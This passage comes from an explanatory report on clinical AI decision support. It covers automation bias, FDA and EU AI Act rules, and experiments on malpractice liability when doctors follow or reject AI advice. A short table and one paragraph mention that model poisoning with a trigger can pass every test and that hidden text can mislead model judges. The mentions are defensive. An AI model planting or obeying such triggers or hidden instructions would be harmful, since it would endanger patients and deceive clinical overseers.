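The improvement was statistically significant when measured against the public labels but not, in the main analysis, against the panel's. Most of it came from the ambiguous images, where experts could not say whether the public labels were right. Seeing the AI's answer raised students' agreement with the public labels by 7.7 points on those images and by 2.5 points on the rest.

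Baltay and colleagues looked for a pattern of errors shared by the AI and the public labels and found none. The panel's members agreed only weakly with one another, so its labels may be no closer to the truth than the public ones. A safer reference would come from several experts who label the cases without seeing any AI output, and it would keep ambiguous cases separate.

### Which problems get through?

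The table covers software faults and deliberate attacks. Several entries are based on how the checks work, because researchers have not tested most of the checks against real attacks in hospitals.

| Check | Faults it can catch | Attacks it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients | Wrong codes, settings and displays that the test cases cover | Those that affect every patient |
| Reference calculation for each patient | Errors between the record and the screen | Tampering between the record and the screen |
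| Input and output rules | Missing, mismatched or impossible values | Crude changes |
| Safety reminders | None directly; they reduce some harmful choices | Some unsafe instructions |
| Model judges | Some poor summaries, but few hallucinations in the Moscow pilot | Uncertain, since hidden text may reach the judge too |
| Disagreement monitoring | Errors peculiar to one model | Poisoning of one model, in theory |
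| Logs and draft comparison | Altered displays and recurring errors, after the event | Altered text and hidden instructions, after the event |
| Drift monitoring | Faults that affect many patients | Large attacks |

A poisoned model can pass every test if none of the test patients has its trigger. A commercially motivated cut-off can also pass if the hospital copies it into its reference tool. The swapped blood tubes, which involve no software fault or attack, would pass every check in the table because the false troponin result is plausible and is the same in every record the software reads. A second troponin test, on blood from a new tube, would probably expose the mistake, but the "low risk" rating gives the doctor a reason not to order one.

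## Who is responsible for a wrong recommendation that a clinician follows?

If Ellen Marsh's doctor reads the software's "low risk" rating and sends her home, and she has a heart attack two days later, two kinds of law apply. Device regulation determines what the developer had to prove before selling the software. Malpractice law determines whether she can claim compensation from the doctor or the hospital. In both the United States and Germany, she would generally have to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care owed to her and that the breach caused her injury. Courts have set few precedents for AI advice, so much of the evidence on whom people would blame comes from experiments with mock jurors.

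### Independent review in American law

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The current version dates from 29 January 2026.

| Criterion | What the software has to do | Example of what fails |
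|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from medical equipment | AI that reads mammograms |
| 2 | Work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines | Software that relies on data with no accepted medical relevance |
| 3 | Support a health professional's decision without directing it | Advice meant for patients |
| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely primarily on it | A sepsis alarm that calls for immediate action |

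The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the data the software needs and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The screen should also show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. If the software found no troponin result under the laboratory's new code and displayed that fact, Mrs Marsh's doctor would know that the 3% risk was unreliable, but would still not know if her blood tubes had been swapped.

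The FDA bases its reading of this criterion partly on automation bias, and its guidance covers errors of both commission and omission. It reasons that people rely more on automated advice in urgent situations because they lack time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion. The guidance cites only one conference paper, from 2004, for the claim about urgency, and newer evidence is mixed, as the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues showed. But the FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the bias, because a doctor with no time to check the advice cannot review it independently.

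Two law firm commentaries, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), describe the FDA's 2026 revision of its guidance as modest. The main concession is that the FDA will not enforce the device rules for software that fails the third criterion because it gives one recommendation instead of a list, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

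One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts future heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, much as QRISK2 did. The FDA will not enforce its device rules for that program, but it will if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A wrong code could corrupt either prediction, and an error in the long-term prediction might go unnoticed for years, as QRISK2's errors did.

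Mrs Marsh's risk model would probably count as a device. In a public briefing in March, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff listed similar software as a device. That software combines a report of a heart tracing with blood results to identify possible heart attacks. Staff also said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

The LLM that drafts her discharge summary might well be exempt. The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can qualify, and its staff said that LLM software may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. But reviewers of AI-written text often miss its errors. The criterion concerns whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the software's output independently, and the FDA has no specific recommendations for testing whether they can. Even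 if a developer describes the software clearly, users might rarely catch its mistakes, especially since explanations have not reliably helped clinicians reject wrong advice.

The guidance also leaves out labelling rules for decision support that a company distributes on behalf of a drug maker, the kind of arrangement behind Practice Fusion's alerts. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on these devices over the coming year and to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices.

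### European duties that do not yet apply

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the developer and the hospital. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. The main duties, as legislators adopted them in 2024, are these:

| Subject | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
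| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Developer | Keep all three at an appropriate level throughout the system's life, state its accuracy in the instructions, and protect it against faults, data poisoning and manipulated inputs |
| Use (Article 26) | Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system and keep its logs |

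These duties cover several problems that doctors cannot see on the screen. A developer who left a model open to data poisoning could be in breach even if every doctor followed its advice in good faith. The oversight duty is harder to assess because Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. Skitka's flight experiment also showed that knowing about automation bias protects people only partly.

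None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, now has until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original deadline was August 2027. Until the new deadline, the EU's existing device law governs medical devices.

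The duties could still change before 2028. Device makers had lobbied for a single set of rules under device law, and their trade association, MedTech Europe, was disappointed not to get it (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). But the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where device law already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act with lighter obligations (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). Germany's association of testing companies warned in September 2026 that the reform of device law could still remove medical devices from the Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*).

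A separate EU directive from 2024 may matter more to an injured patient. It extends product liability to software, so a patient can claim compensation from the maker of a defective program without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

British rules for generative AI are still being developed. Officials from the MHRA and the FDA discussed frameworks better suited to it at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. A 2020 article, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare and that the final decision remained with the clinician. In the QRISK2 case, the supplier, TPP, paid for the reviews of patients' records without a court ruling, although GPs had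 to carry them out.

### Why disagreeing with an AI can look negligent

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) drew attention to a study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, which *NEJM AI* published in May 2025. The participants were 1,334 American adults, none of them recruited as radiologists. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results in detail.

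Each participant read about one of two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer, and the patient died. Each case had five versions, and the researchers randomly assigned about 130 people to each version. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many decided against the radiologist.

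| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist missed an abnormality that the AI had found, the radiologist did worse than with no AI, by 17 percentage points in the first case and 13.5 in the second. When the AI had missed it too, the result did not differ significantly from having no AI. Following a wrong "normal" result therefore seems to give a doctor little protection, but rejecting a correct alarm counts against them.

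In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right. A more reasonable inference could have the same effect. Even a juror who doesn't believe AI is perfect could reason that if software found the bleed, it was detectable, so a careful radiologist might have found it too.

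Telling participants about false alarms gave them a reason why a competent radiologist might have dismissed this one. It reduced decisions against the radiologist by 24 points in the bleed case but by only 5.6 points in the cancer case, which could easily be chance. The results therefore give good support only in the bleed case for Bernstein's claim that error rates "clearly reduced the perceived liability". Participants also decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case.

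A second experiment, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), tested treatment decisions instead of missed findings. The fictional patient had ovarian cancer and was harmed after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected that advice. The participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians took part because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side.

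Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
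| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults | Non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.) In every row, participants rated the same dose as more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, and four of the six differences were statistically significant. Among American adults, the AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points, which is small compared with the variation between individuals. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier American experiment with the same case, also found that accepting AI advice made doctors look less liable.

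Both this experiment and the radiology study, in which agreeing with the AI gave no significant protection, are compatible with a penalty for disagreeing and little or no reward for agreeing. Their results seem to conflict, but Tacconelli and colleagues compared doctors who followed the AI with doctors who rejected it, and had no version without AI. The chemotherapy results are also limited because they are ratings of reasonableness, not verdicts, and come from a single invented case.

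### What should a doctor do who suspects an error?

A radiologist who thinks an AI alarm is false has little to gain from dismissing it. If she dismisses it and is wrong, the alarm can become evidence against her, and some hospitals keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. She can protect herself by ordering another scan, but that burdens the patient. Bernstein told Axios that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

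If radiologists in the German mammography programme had protected themselves by sending every woman with a safety-net alert for further tests, about 2,200 women would have had those tests instead of 541.

In Mrs Marsh's case, the same incentive benefits the patient. A doctor who doubts the "low risk" rating can order a second troponin test, and nobody is likely to sue over a few more hours in hospital. Agreeing with a wrong all-clear gives the doctor little legal protection, so ordering the test is safer for both of them.

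The incentive is most dangerous when following the advice can hurt the patient. Suppose an AI recommends the usual dose of a drug because the record wrongly shows normal kidney function. A doctor who suspects the error has to depart from both the AI's advice and standard care. In the chemotherapy experiment, American adults rated that combination the least reasonable. They judged accepting and rejecting unusual AI advice about equally reasonable, so a doctor who rejects such advice is in a better position. The law may therefore discourage doctors most from challenging errors that look like standard care, which are also hard to notice.

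A doctor can reduce the legal risk by checking the source data and recording the reason for disagreeing with the AI. Bettelheim reports that a later study by Bernstein's group found that double-checking AI results could reduce malpractice risk, but doctors may not have time for it. Detailed logs could also help a doctor prove that the screen showed false information. But they record every warning that a doctor dismissed, so a hospital that introduces them for safety may make its doctors more reluctant to overrule the software.

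### Should the doctor answer for the final decision?

There is a good case for keeping final responsibility with the doctor. Mrs Marsh's doctor can see how ill she looks, ask about her pain and repeat a test, none of which the software can do. If the duty is clearly the doctor's, she also knows whom to hold to account, and the doctor cannot excuse a careless discharge by saying the software recommended it. If the doctor, hospital and developer each had only a vague share of responsibility, each could blame the other two. Radiologists disagree about this. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

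The main objection is that people cannot fairly be held responsible for errors they had no reasonable way to detect. Its strength depends on the fault. If the screen shows "0.18% risk" and the results page shows a troponin of 38, a doctor who never opened the results has a weak excuse. If the nurse swapped the tubes, even a careful doctor could have made the same decision, and the hospital is better placed to prevent the mistake. If a payer secretly raised the cut-off for "low risk", only the payer and the people who helped could have revealed it.

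Malpractice law already makes some allowance for this, because it compares the doctor with a competent practitioner in the same circumstances. But people may not apply that standard evenly. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls the technology. They note that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

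Responsibility is hardest to assign when an error is visible but easily missed. Most physicians in the experiment with replies to patients let such errors through. If reasonable care means what most doctors do, missing such an error is not negligent and the patient may have no claim against the doctor, but most doctors would fall short of a standard based on what they could find with unlimited time. Tacconelli and colleagues describe a standard between these two, in which courts ask what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. Time is one of those resources, so a hospital that allows two minutes to review a long summary should bear part of the responsibility for what its doctors miss.

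The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants legislators to shift more of the responsibility away from doctors. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a buyer pay for a vendor's legal losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI tools as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). It wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use.

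The AMA has an obvious interest in protecting its members, but its point about required products is sound, because a doctor who must use a product has less control over the risk. Removing all liability from doctors would go too far, because they would have less reason to check the output. Leaving all liability with doctors, however, gives developers less reason to fix the product.

The words "as intended" could also leave a large gap in the AMA's proposed protection. To qualify for the American exemption from device regulation, a developer has to intend clinicians to review the basis of the software's advice. If a doctor misses an error that such a review would have revealed, the developer can argue that the doctor did not use the product as intended and is therefore not protected.
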